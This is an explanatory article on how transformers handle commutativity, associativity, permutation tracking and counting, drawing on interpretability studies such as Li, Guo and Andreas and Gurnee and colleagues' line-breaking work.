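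### Do models pool the operands?

Chang and colleagues also construct, in their Theorem 2.1, transformer weights for which the vector at the "=" is identical for every operand ordering, provided the operator is commutative. This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show that training finds such weights.

They therefore measured how much the vectors at each layer varied across orderings of the same numbers. As the training set grew, the vectors for + varied less and less compared with those for ⊖, ◁ and ▷. That fits the prediction, but the other three operations are an imperfect control. Reordering changes their correct answers, so their vectors have to differ by the last layers, whether or not the model pools operands for +.

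How similarly other small models treat the two operands depends heavily on their architecture. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 and measured how the score of a possible answer responds to small changes in each operand's vector. The responses for the two operands must be the same if the model simply adds the two vectors. Their similarity was 99.37% in the model with fixed, uniform attention and 33.36% in the one with ordinary attention.

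The second model may still be commutative despite its lower figure. The product $xy$, for example, is commutative, but it changes at rate $y$ when $x$ varies and at rate $x$ when $y$ varies. The lower figure suggests that the model does something other than add the two vectors. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two models use different algorithms.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this. They sorted the MLP neurons into groups that respond to the same periodic pattern and examined each group as a whole. In both kinds of transformer, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and these were the two dimensions of a pooled vector. A network without attention that received the operands' vectors side by side needed four dimensions, two for each operand. All of these networks trained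 on the same commutative sums, so the pooling probably comes from an architecture that adds vectors, not from commutativity alone.

A model can also use commutativity without discarding the order of the factors. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on lists of products written in letters whose meanings change from one list to the next. If the list gives $yx = z$ and the model has to complete $xy =$, one attention head copies the $z$. If the list also contains $xy$, the head attends to that instead, so it has access to the order and uses the swapped product as a fallback. The training data included noncommutative operations, with no operator sign to mark them. When the head attends to a swapped product for one of these operations, it usually copies the wrong answer.

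Nobody appears to have published a layer-by-layer comparison of the two orders of an addition in a pretrained language model. One could compare the vectors at the "=" for 23 + 48 and 48 + 23, with 23 − 48 and 48 − 23 as the control. Including 31 + 40, which also equals 71 but has different operands, would help show whether any similarity comes from the shared result or the shared operands. Patching the vector at the "=" from one order into the other would reveal little, because both runs already produce 71.

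### Mismatched answers in large models

For pretrained models, the main evidence is whether they give the same answer to $A + B$ and $B + A$. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 leading models of the time on sums of two integers up to $2^{64}$, which has 20 digits. They concluded that the models match patterns instead of applying the rules of addition, partly because the two answers often differed. (This is a different Yan from the one who used the logit lens on Llama 3.)

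The commutativity test gave seven open-weight models 50,000 pairs of sums that differed only in the order of the numbers. When the models always chose the most likely token, Llama 3.1 8B got one order right and the other wrong in 13,324 pairs, or 27%. (The abstract by Yan and colleagues gives the maximum as 20%.) But this model got only 43% of all the sums right, and a model that makes many mistakes will often get just one of the two orders wrong. If it gets a share $p$ of sums right and its errors in the two orders are independent, it will get exactly one order right in $2p(1-p)$ of the pairs.

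| Model | Sums right | Mismatches if errors were independent | Mismatches found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 22,100 | 11,918 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 24,600 | 13,324 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.0% | 14,100 | 7,442 |

All three models got one order right and the other wrong only about half as often as they would if the errors were independent. By the same calculation, when Llama 3.1 8B got one order right, it got the other right about 69% of the time, well above its overall accuracy of 43%. These estimates are rough because the accuracies come from runs that chose tokens with some randomness. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a mismatch means that either order alone is right, or only that $A + B$ is right and $B + A$ is wrong. Under the second definition, the expected rates would be half as large, slightly below the observed ones.

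So most of the mismatches are not evidence that the models lack a rule for commutativity. Agreement between the two orders doesn't prove that they have the rule either, because swapped sums have the same digits and carries and are about equally hard.

Some of the mismatches are not random, however. Yan and colleagues also ran each sum ten times with random sampling. For 1,771 pairs (3.5%), Llama 3.3 70B was right every time in one order and wrong every time in the other. Independent errors on each attempt would almost never produce that pattern. Qwen2.5 72B, which got 96% of sums right, had only 25 such pairs. Llama 3.1 8B had 6, but this doesn't show that it adds consistently, because a model that gets 43% of sums right seldom gets a hard one right ten times in a row.

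Even these persistent mismatches provide little evidence about the vectors inside the models. The models were prompted to work step by step, so the two orders led to different written text, and the error may have arisen anywhere in that text. A test of pooling would require the models to answer directly, without written steps.

In their other main test, Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with letters, so that 1996 + 126 became "dcce + dae". Accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 93.4% to 9.6% for GPT-4o. They argue that changing the symbols would not affect a model that had the abstract rule for addition.

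The letters make the task harder in other ways, though. The prompt supplies a table of 55 single-letter sums that lists each pair in only one order ("a + d" but not "d + a"), so the model has to apply commutativity to look up the other 45. It then has to carry in unfamiliar symbols across as many as 20 columns. Errors compound across columns, so a model that handled each column correctly 80% of the time would get only 7% of 12-column sums right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before it answers, got 56% of the letter sums right.

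## What does associativity predict, and do transformers use it?

An operation is associative if the grouping of its operands never changes the result, as in $(a+b)+c = a+(b+c)$. This means you can choose which neighbouring operands to combine first, as long as you keep them in the same order. Changing the order requires commutativity, and an operation can obey either law without the other.

| | Order doesn't matter | Order matters |
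|---|---|---|
| Grouping doesn't matter | addition, multiplication | carrying out shuffles in turn |
| Grouping matters | averaging two numbers | subtraction |

Averaging two numbers is commutative, since their order doesn't change the result, but it isn't associative. If you average 2 and 4 and then average the result with 8, you get 5.5, but if you average 4 and 8 first and then average the result with 2, you get 4. Subtraction isn't commutative, and it isn't associative either, since (10 − 5) − 2 is 3 and 10 − (5 − 2) is 7.

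A shuffle is an instruction for rearranging objects, such as "swap the first two". If three cards lie in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so the order of shuffles matters. But you can group a sequence of three shuffles either way without changing the result. If you work out in advance what the second and third do together and treat them as a single shuffle, the cards still go through the same moves in the same order.

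### Why free grouping saves layers

Adding eight numbers from left to right takes seven steps, each of which has to wait for the one before. Associativity allows a different grouping:

$$((a+b)+(c+d))+((e+f)+(g+h)).$$

The four innermost sums don't depend on one another, so a parallel machine can do them all in one round. A second round adds the results in pairs, and a third gives the total, for seven additions in three rounds. Each round halves the number of terms, so $n$ terms need $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up. Adding 1,000 terms takes 10 rounds, compared with 999 steps when adding them one at a time.

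A transformer is a parallel machine of this kind, since each layer processes every position at once and only the layers have to run in order. If each layer can combine two neighbouring results, 32 layers can cover $2^{32}$ items (over 4 billion), while a tally that adds one item per layer would cover about 32. A model could count the same way, by adding up partial counts. As with commutativity, associativity only makes this grouping possible, and we can't tell from correct answers which grouping a model used.

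A model does not necessarily have to work step by step when an operation is not associative. It can treat 10 − 5 − 2 as 10 + (−5) + (−2) and group the terms however it likes. More generally, for any procedure that updates a running state, a model can treat each input as a function that turns the old state into the new one. Composing functions is always associative, so the model can combine them in a tree and apply the result to the starting state. Each intermediate result is then a whole function, which requires a table with $k$ entries if the state has $k$ possible values.

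Carrying in column addition is an example. A column whose digits add up to 10 or more always passes on a carry, a column that adds up to 8 or less never does, and a column that adds up to 9 passes one on only if it receives one. Any run of neighbouring columns also behaves in one of these three ways, so a model could work out the carries for a long sum by combining runs in a tree. The order of the columns matters because the leftmost column that doesn't add up to 9 determines whether the run passes on a carry.

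### What each method would leave inside the model

Suppose a model reads eight items and has to give the running total at each one. It could work step by step, in a tree, or by pooling. In pooling, a single attention head averages the vectors it reads with equal weights, and multiplying by the number of items gives the total. This takes one layer for any number of items, but it requires commutativity as well as associativity because a plain sum of vectors discards their order.

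The table shows how many of the eight running totals are complete after each layer, assuming each layer does one step, one round or one pooling.

| After layer | Step by step | Tree | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The partial results differ too. At the eighth position, the tree method produces $g+h$, then $e+f+g+h$, then the total. The step-by-step method leaves only $h$ there until layer 7, and pooling produces no subtotals at that position.

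Sums are a poor place to look for these differences because a linear probe can do the adding itself, as with the sums of several numbers in pretrained models. Shuffles avoid this problem. If each of two shuffles either makes the same swap or does nothing, the objects end up swapped only when exactly one of the shuffles makes the swap. The four possible cases have the same structure as the last digits of 0 + 0, 5 + 5, 0 + 5 and 5 + 0, so no linear probe can get all of them right from two shuffles stored separately. If a linear probe can read the combined shuffle, the model has done some of the combining itself.

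### Why five objects are the hard case

Mathematicians call the set of all shuffles of $n$ objects $S_n$. The set $S_3$ contains 6 shuffles, and $S_5$ contains 120. The order of the shuffles matters in both, but $S_3$ has a shortcut for computing the combined result.

If the three objects are the corners of a triangle, every shuffle is a rotation, possibly combined with a flip, and each flip reverses the direction of all later rotations. A model can find the result of a long list of shuffles by counting the flips before each rotation to get its direction, then adding up the rotations modulo 3. Both steps are kinds of counting, which a fixed number of layers can do by pooling. A task can therefore be non-commutative without needing many layers.

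Barrington's theorem, from 1986, explains why five objects are different. It concerns NC1, the class of yes-or-no questions that circuits of two-input gates can answer with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. The theorem converts any such question into a list of shuffles of five objects, where a single bit of the input determines each shuffle. Carrying out the whole list leaves the objects in place if the answer is no and rearranges them in one particular way if it is yes. The list's length is polynomial in the input's length, so anything that can follow five objects through a long list of shuffles can also answer every question in NC1.

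The key step in the proof is building an AND gate out of shuffles, which three cards can illustrate. Suppose $x$ swaps the first two cards if it is true, and $y$ swaps the last two if it is true. We apply $x$, $y$, $x$, $y$ in that order. If only one of them is true, its swap happens twice and cancels out. If both are true, ABC becomes CAB, so the cards end up in a new order only when both are true.

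This gate outputs a rotation. Feeding two such outputs into another AND gate means combining two rotations, and rotations of three objects commute, so everything cancels and the method fails. With four objects, it fails at a slightly greater depth. With five, some pairs of five-object cycles combine into another five-object cycle, so the gates can be nested to any depth. Each level makes the list four times as long, so a depth of $\log_2 n$ takes $4^{\log_2 n} = n^2$ shuffles.

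The theorem bears on transformers because Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that transformers with a fixed number of layers, whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input's length, can solve only problems in the class TC0. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines TC0 as the problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. (A threshold gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on.) The $S_3$ task is in TC0. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, the $S_5$ task is not in TC0, so no such transformer can solve it for lists of every length.

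Under this limit, the number of layers has to grow with the length, and the tree method shows that logarithmic growth is enough. The limit gives no minimum number of layers for a particular length, such as 100 shuffles.

### Is the assumption behind the limit still standing?

Nobody appears to have published a proof by early December 2026 that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or that the two are equal. *Topology inside NC¹* (2026), from September, gives an idea of how far away a proof of the first kind then was. It concerns a class within TC0 whose circuits use AND gates, OR gates and gates that test divisibility by a fixed number $m$. When $m$ is composite, it was still unknown whether that class contains every problem solvable in exponential time. A proof that TC0 can't do everything in NC1 would have answered this at once, because every problem in NC1 is solvable in exponential time. (The argument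 applies to circuits that may be designed separately for each input length.)

AI-generated proofs then settled many old questions in complexity theory within weeks. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list dated 7 October, has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. One shows that randomness adds nothing to what a computer with logarithmic memory can do, but none resolves whether TC0 equals NC1. The 2026 reports numbered 280 to 327 in the repository ECCC (2026), most of them from late October and November, don't resolve it either. In November, Anthropic published a proof that the algebraic classes VP and VNP differ, which the blog Computational Complexity explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). That proof doesn't settle whether TC0 equals NC1, because it is about circuits that build polynomials by adding and multiplying.

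The limit on transformers is therefore still conditional, though complexity theorists generally expect the condition to hold. If the two classes turned out to be equal, the tree method would still work, but there would be no reason to think that a model needs it.

### Which method do trained models learn?

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers on these tasks. Each input was a list of 100 shuffles from $S_3$ or $S_5$, and the model had to give the arrangement of the objects after every shuffle. For each task they generated a million lists, used 90% for training and kept the rest for analysis. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text.

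They set out in advance what probes and patches should find under four methods. Two of these were the step-by-step method and a constant-depth method like the shortcut for $S_3$. The third, which they call the associative algorithm, is the tree method, arranged so that every position gets its own running result. Let $p_\ell(t)$ be the combined shuffle held at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Each layer looks back twice as far as the one before:

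$$p_\ell(t) = p_{\ell-1}(t-2^{\ell-1})\; p_{\ell-1}(t),$$

where the shuffle on the left happens first. After one layer, each position covers the last two shuffles, then the last four, then the last eight. Seven layers cover 128, which is enough for a list of 100, and Pythia-160M has 12.

Each intermediate result here is a combination of several shuffles, not an arrangement of the objects. After layer 3, position 50 holds the combined effect of shuffles 43 to 50. A model can work this out without knowing where the objects were after shuffle 42, because it combines functions instead of updating a state.

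The fourth method, which Li and colleagues call the parity-associative algorithm, begins with parity. Any shuffle can be built from swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which is the same whichever swaps are used. The parity of a whole list of shuffles is the sum of their parities, modulo 2. That sum is commutative, so a model can compute it by pooling in a few layers. This rules out half of the possible arrangements (60 of the 120 for $S_5$, or 3 of the 6 for $S_3$), and the model then uses a tree to decide among the rest.

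#### The evidence from patching and probing

The patching experiment ran the model on a list of shuffles and on the same list with its first shuffle changed. It then repeated the changed run with the original run's vectors restored at one layer, from the first position up to a cutoff, and measured how far the cutoff had to extend before the model gave the original answer.

The table of running totals also gives the cutoff that each method predicts for eight shuffles. Under the tree method, restoring the first position is enough before layer 1. After layer 1, the first shuffle's information needed for the final answer has moved to the second position, so the cutoff has to reach the second position. It has to reach the fourth position after layer 2 and the eighth after layer 3.

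Some of the trained models showed this doubling pattern. Others showed it too, but also had a region at intermediate layers where restoring the vectors only partly restored the answer, and the models gave arrangements with the wrong parity. This fits the parity-first method, because the parity of the changed list has already reached the final position by those layers, and restoring earlier positions can't correct it. When the changed shuffle had the same parity as the original, no correction was needed, so the average restoration over both cases is about half.

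The probes led to the same classification of every model. In all of them, the share of arrangements that a linear probe could read grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected from a tree-like method. The step-by-step method would have made the same number readable at each additional layer, and the constant-depth method would have made them all readable at once. In the parity-first models, a probe could read the parity from fairly early layers. These models also had early heads that attended to the odd shuffles, which a model has to count to get the parity. Li and colleagues found no such heads in the other models, where attention in later layers became sparse and tree-like.

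In some of the models that used the plain tree method, a linear probe could not decode the parity at any layer. But these models gave the right arrangement, which determines the parity, so the information must have been present in a form that the probe couldn't decode.

Li and colleagues say that the predicted patterns are necessary for each method but not sufficient. A model might, for example, combine three neighbours in some layers and two in others and still look roughly exponential. The results make it very unlikely that the models handled one shuffle per layer, and a 12-layer model couldn't get through 100 shuffles that way. The evidence so far therefore supports grouping across layers more firmly than the exact formula.

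It is surprising that none of the models appears to have fully learned the constant-depth method that exists for $S_3$, the permutations of three objects. The parity-first models learned the part that deals with flips but used a tree for the rotations, which they could also have added up by pooling. So we can't infer how many layers a trained model will use from the smallest number the task requires.

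#### What decides between them

Which method a model learns can depend even on the order of the training examples. Li and colleagues varied the architecture, size, starting weights and data order, and found that architecture and starting weights mattered most, while size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the plain tree if they had been pretrained and the parity-first method if they had not.

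Earlier training on another task could also change which method a model learned. Models that first learned to predict only the parity then learned the parity-first method, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the plain tree. Other models first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents made of the six shuffles of $S_3$, where some shuffles tended to appear together. These models always learned the plain tree. Documents made of random shuffles had no effect, so the statistical structure of the documents mattered, not just the extra training.

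Early in training, parity-first models learn the parity for the whole list before they get the arrangements right, while plain-tree models improve on both together. Both types are nearly perfect up to about the length they were trained on and then fail abruptly, but plain-tree models generally stay accurate on longer lists than parity-first models do. As lists get longer, parity-first models start getting the arrangement wrong before they get the parity wrong. Their second stage seems to be the weak point, and Li and colleagues suspect that it relies on brittle heuristics or memorisation.

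Pretrained models may reuse this machinery for code, games or stories, where they also have to track a changing state. Li and colleagues did not settle this, because they tested only models trained specifically on shuffles.

### Making a transformer take one step per layer

An independent experimenter who wanted to compare how different architectures represent a sequential procedure found it surprisingly difficult to train models to use the step-by-step method instead of a tree.

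The experimenter first tried tasks that proved too difficult, then turned to chains of variables that each equal plus or minus another variable. The model learned this quickly, but by counting the minus signs, which takes one layer and can be done in any order. The experimenter therefore switched to the six symmetries of a triangle, which are equivalent to the six shuffles in $S_3$. The model had to combine a sequence of six, with repeats allowed. Going step by step requires a table of 6 × 6 = 36 entries that the model can reuse at every step, while memorising every sequence requires $6^6$ = 46,656 entries.

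Two eight-layer transformers had the same design but were trained differently. Model B was trained to predict every token, as language models normally are. Model A was first trained to predict only the final answer, so it could use the other positions for intermediate results. Once its answers were always right, it was trained to predict every token.

The logit lens, applied at the operator signs between the symmetries and at the answer position, decoded the six successive values in model A at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5. One of the two values at layer 1 was decoded barely above chance. In model B, the intermediate values were never decoded above chance, and the final answer appeared at about layer 3, too early for the model to have computed six steps one after another.

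Ablation supported the difference between the models. The experimenter identified the layer by which each intermediate value had to exist if the model was working step by step. Zeroing the vectors at that layer ruined model A's accuracy but not model B's. Zeroing them only after that layer left both models at about 100%, as expected if the necessary information had already reached later positions.

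Model A was therefore mostly sequential, but it didn't take exactly one step per layer. Two pairs of values share a layer, and a layer can't compute one value from another that it is still computing at a different position. The experimenter suspects the model took four ordinary steps, used a larger combined table for the fifth value and then took one more step.

The experimenter's explanation is that model B memorised the 46,656 answers. That is possible, but model B could also have combined the symmetries in a tree. A tree needs only three rounds to combine six symmetries, and model B had the answer by about layer 3. The logit lens would probably not have revealed the tree's partial results, because the experimenter looked for running results from the start of the list, and a tree also combines neighbours in the middle. Probing for a result such as the product of the third and fourth symmetries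 would help to tell the two explanations apart.

Even model A's method depended on the random seed, on giving longer lists more weight in training, and on the initial phase of training, in which the model predicted only the final answer. A transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly learned the sequential method more easily, perhaps because it has to store the 36-entry table only once, whereas an ordinary transformer needs a copy in every layer that takes a step. But it too failed to learn the method when trained to predict every token from the start.

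## How do language models count?

Researchers have found that language models use quite different mechanisms to say the next number word and to count the items in a list.

### Saying the next number

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports attention heads that produce the next member of an ordered series. A successor head that attends to "Monday" makes "Tuesday" more likely as the next token, and one that attends to "7" makes "8" more likely. Many other heads copy, so attending to "Monday" makes "Monday" itself more likely. Successor heads appeared in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. For numbers, the heads relied on features shared by numbers with the same last digit, and editing these features changed which number a head made more likely.

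A successor head needs to read only the 7 to continue "5, 6, 7,". It can't count "apple, apple, apple" by itself because the list contains no number to start from. But if a model numbers the items as it lists them ("1. apple, 2. apple"), each label is the successor of the one before, and the last label is the total. This may be why list-counting errors disappeared when Ait Hou and colleagues made models enumerate the items. A model could also use a successor step internally, turning a running count of 3 at one item into a 4 at the next, though this seems to be untested.

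### Why attention measures shares

An attention head at the end of a list can read every item at once, but its weights always add up to 1, so its output is an average. If a head gives equal weight to each letter in "a b a a" and has no information about their positions, it outputs three quarters of the vector for "a" plus one quarter of the vector for "b". The output for "a b a a a b a a" is the same. If the list contains only a's, the head outputs the vector for "a" whether there are 3 of them or 300.

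A fixed token at the start of the prompt solves this problem. If the head ignores the b's and gives equal weight to the start token and to each of $k$ a's, the start token receives a weight of

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

which depends only on the count. The weight is 0.25 for three a's and 0.20 for four, which are easy to tell apart. For 30 and 31, it is 0.0323 and 0.0313, a difference about fifty times smaller. The count is still there in principle, but later layers have to amplify a tiny difference to recover it.

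*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much amplification this takes in a minimal model with one head, no MLP and a linear read-out of the count. The head can give the fixed token, placed at the end of the input, $\gamma$ times the weight of an item. When there is nothing else to attend to, $k$ items together receive $k/(k+\gamma)$ of the attention. A larger $\gamma$ makes the steps between counts more equal but also smaller. With $\gamma$ = 20,000, multiplying the items' combined weight by 20,000 gives 99.5 for 100 items, which is barely enough to round to 100. Without normalisation, the size of the weight vectors has to grow in proportion to the maximum length $L$.

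If the model normalises after attention and can learn how strongly to scale each coordinate, the required size grows only as $L^{3/4}$. Normalisation rescales each vector to a fixed length, but the vector's direction still encodes the count, and the directions for different counts stay nearly evenly spaced for longer. These results concern which weights could make the model count, and training may not find them.

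*Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) describes two strategies for the histogram task in one-layer models. In this task, the model reports how often each token occurs in the sequence, so the answer for "b a b c b" is 3, 1, 3, 1, 3. In one, the relation-based strategy, each token compares itself with all the others and attends to its matches and to a fixed token. Shaffy and colleagues explain that a single MLP neuron is then enough to turn the resulting attention weight into a count.

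The inventory-based strategy does not use the fixed token. Attention averages the whole sequence, and the MLP computes how much of the average comes from the current letter, using one neuron for each letter of the alphabet. Since the average gives only shares, the model also needs the sequence's length to turn them into counts. A 26-letter alphabet needs only 26 neurons, but a language model with over 100,000 different tokens would need far more. A pretrained model is therefore unlikely to keep a full inventory, though it might keep one for a small set such as the letters.

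### Running counts in lists

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, looked for counts inside pretrained models, mainly Qwen2.5, using lists of up to nine items. They found the logit lens too noisy for numbers, so they built CountScope. It copies the vectors of one token, such as the fifth "apple", into a short prompt that contains a placeholder item and asks how many items there are. If the model answers 5, the copied vectors conveyed that count. Unlike a probe, this shows that the model itself can use the number.

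In lists of identical items, each item encoded its own position. The fifth produced the answer 5 with a probability of 1.00, and the ninth produced 9 with a probability of 0.84. Lists of different items gave less clear results, and the sixth item produced a 5 more often than a 6. In those lists, the commas gave much clearer results. From the second comma on, each one encoded the number of the next item, so the third comma encoded 4. When Hasani and colleagues replaced every comma's vectors with those of the first comma, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.75 for identical items and 0.97 for different ones. The model evidently relies on separators, which may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 5 counts so much further with commas than with section signs.

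These numbers are closer to a count of the current run of items than to positions in the list or totals for each type of item. In a list of two apples, three oranges and then four more apples, the last apple conveys a 4, whereas a position code would give 9 and a correct count of the apples would give 6. The count restarts when a type of item returns after a long enough gap, but not after a single item of another type.

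A model could keep a running count or gather all the items at the end. To find out which it does, Hasani and colleagues replaced the vectors of the first $k$ items of one list with those of the last $k$ items of another. If the list supplying the vectors has five items, the list receiving them has four and $k$ is 2, a running count should carry on from 5, so that the next item is counted as 6 and the final answer is 7. They found this effect and scored it by averaging the rise in the probability of the predicted answer and the fall in that of the original one. With $k$ = 2, the score was 0.90 when the question came before the list but only 0.16 when it came after. The evidence for a running count is therefore good when the model has already been asked to count, and weak otherwise.

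The model seems to answer with the largest count it can find, rather than simply reading its answer from the last item. When Hasani and colleagues replaced the last item with one from a longer list, the answer tended to follow the longer list. When they used one from a shorter list, the answer tended to be one less than the true count.

To find which layers do the counting, they copied an item's vectors only up to a certain layer and let the model compute the rest. The numbers from 1 to 9 became decodable one after another between layers 5 and 16 of the model's 28. A tally that uses another layer for each item would produce this pattern, whereas a tree could cover nine items in four rounds. But the model may instead estimate all the counts early and need more layers to sharpen the larger ones.

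#### Splitting a list into parts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) then tried dividing long lists into parts with vertical bars. They asked models to count the items either in one go or with intermediate steps. For divided lists, the steps were to write down a count for each part and add up the counts.

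| Model and list length | Whole list, answer only | Whole list, with steps | Parts, answer only | Parts, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 11–20 items | 38% | 45% | 20% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 41–50 items | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B, 11–20 items | 80% | 29% | 8% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B, 41–50 items | 0% | 0% | 1% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 items | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 items | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

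Splitting the list usually helps only if the model also writes down the partial counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception, probably because it reasons before it answers. The paper reasonably presents splitting as a way around the limits of depth, but the smaller models were still wrong on about three quarters of the lists with 41 to 50 items. Such a list has about six parts, so Qwen's 24% accuracy is roughly what one would expect if it got each part right 79% of the time.

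The results for undivided lists also make it unlikely that models count strictly one item per layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and gave the exact count for 49% of lists with 21 to 30 items. If it too needed several layers to start counting and several more to produce the answer, it would have too few left to count 30 items one layer at a time. It may count several items at once, or estimate the total from shares of attention.

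CountScope showed that Qwen2.5 7B restarted its count at every vertical bar. The last comma of each part reliably held that part's count, as did the last item of the first part. When the model wrote the count for a part, attention heads in layers 19 to 23 read from those last tokens. Blocking heads one at a time hurt counting most in layer 22, where head 13 mattered most for the partial counts and head 1 for the total.

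Hasani and colleagues also swapped vectors between two written answers, one with the partial counts 7, 4 and 8 and the other with 5, 6 and 3. Swapping the vectors for the second part in layers 18 to 24 should change the totals from 19 and 14 to 21 and 12, and in experiments of this kind the totals did follow the swapped counts. So the model gets its total from the partial counts it has written, and it uses them in these layers. In the earlier experiment, a count of 9 could not be decoded until layer 16. If the model has to fetch the partial counts in layers 19 to 23, it has only four layers left to add them in the same forward pass, which could explain why dividing the list doesn't help without written steps.

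### Counting characters in a line

The most detailed account of counting in a large model comes from a study of line breaking, a task not designed to test counting. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, so a model that predicts such text has to determine whether the next word will fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Tokens aren't labelled with their lengths, so the model has to learn how long each one is, add up the characters since the last line break, and compare the total with the width of earlier lines.

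A linear probe could estimate the character count from the residual stream after layer 1, the model's second layer, with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (1 is perfect) and a typical error of about five characters. But when Gurnee and colleagues averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Spacing 150 values along a straight line would require either enormous vectors or very small gaps, whereas a curve can keep the vectors at a similar length and neighbouring counts further apart.

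The heads that build this curve use the previous line break much as the small models use a fixed token. Each head attends only to the line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so if a head starts to spread its attention after 8 tokens and covers up to 8 more, its output represents about 32 characters while it attends only to the line break, and about 64 once it no longer attends to the line break at all. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Different heads switch at different points, so each has to be precise only over its own range, and together they avoid some of the crowding that occurs with a single head at high counts. The outputs of five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

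Two interventions show that the model uses the curve. Gurnee and colleagues first zeroed the directions that hold the count, in a single early layer. This made the model's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break. In the second test, the model was 42 characters into a line and had to predict either "aluminum" or a line break. They replaced the part of the vectors that represents 42 with the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three adjacent early layers. Replacing just those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

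Later heads compare the count with the line width. They rotate one curve against the other so that a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the count is slightly below the width. Several such heads, each tuned to a different distance, together estimate how many characters remain. About 90% of the way through the model, this estimate and the length of the likely next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. This decision comes much later than the counting, which happens in the first few layers.

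Gurnee and colleagues also used their knowledge of the mechanism to break it. In files that record changes to code, the characters "@@" mark a place where a new line count might start. Inserting them into ordinary prose drew the attention of some counting heads away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the few with a large effect were also related to code or used as separators.

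#### The attempt to repeat it in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in openly available models. It used text wrapped at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe at every layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | $R^2$ at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 3 | 0.744 |
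| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 5 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 5 | 0.852 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 6 | 0.363 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 6 | 0.724 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 11 | 0.868 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 18 | 0.491 |

The stronger models also had smooth curves ordered by character count, so this part of the finding seems general. Larger models were not always more accurate. Pythia 410M predicted 63.8% of line breaks correctly, compared with 19.7% for the much larger GPT-2 XL, and T-Tech suggests that the difference comes from how much wrapped text the training data contained.

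The layer results are harder to interpret. The best layer was never one of the first two, where Haiku's count was already clear. But T-Tech used only one line width, so the number of characters remaining was always 150 minus the number so far, and a linear probe that can read one can read the other. A late peak might therefore come from the layers that compare the count with the width. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by using many widths. A model with a low $R^2$ may still be able to count characters. The Gemma 3 models predicted between 63.9% and 75.1% of line breaks correctly, even though the probe did badly on the Gemma 3 model in the table. T-Tech did not intervene on the models, so its results don't show which layers the models need.

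### Wrong answers with the right count inside

Several studies from 2026 report that a probe can often recover the true count from a model's internal vectors when the model is about to give the wrong one. Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 prompts, which covered five kinds of item, with 20 lists of each kind at every length from 3 to 15. They fitted probes to the vectors just before the answer, using 520 lists of common words. When a model miscounted a list, the probe gave the true length 85% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Probes fitted to shuffled lengths got about 7% right.

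Probes fitted to the model's own answer recovered its wrong answers only 40% to 76% of the time. Qwen writes 12 as two tokens, so the vector before the answer has to encode only the 1. The low recovery rate therefore doesn't establish that the model represents the true count more firmly than the false one.

The models made different mistakes on the same lists. Qwen2.5 32B counted every 10-item list of common words correctly but only 5% of the 11-item lists, for which it usually answered 12. Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd lengths with nearby even ones. OLMo 2 32B favoured a few middle-sized numbers, and Llama 3.1 70B nearly always counted too low. If the models failed only because the items were hard to read, we would expect their mistakes to be more alike. All seven models also did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, even though the random strings have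 about four times as many tokens per item.

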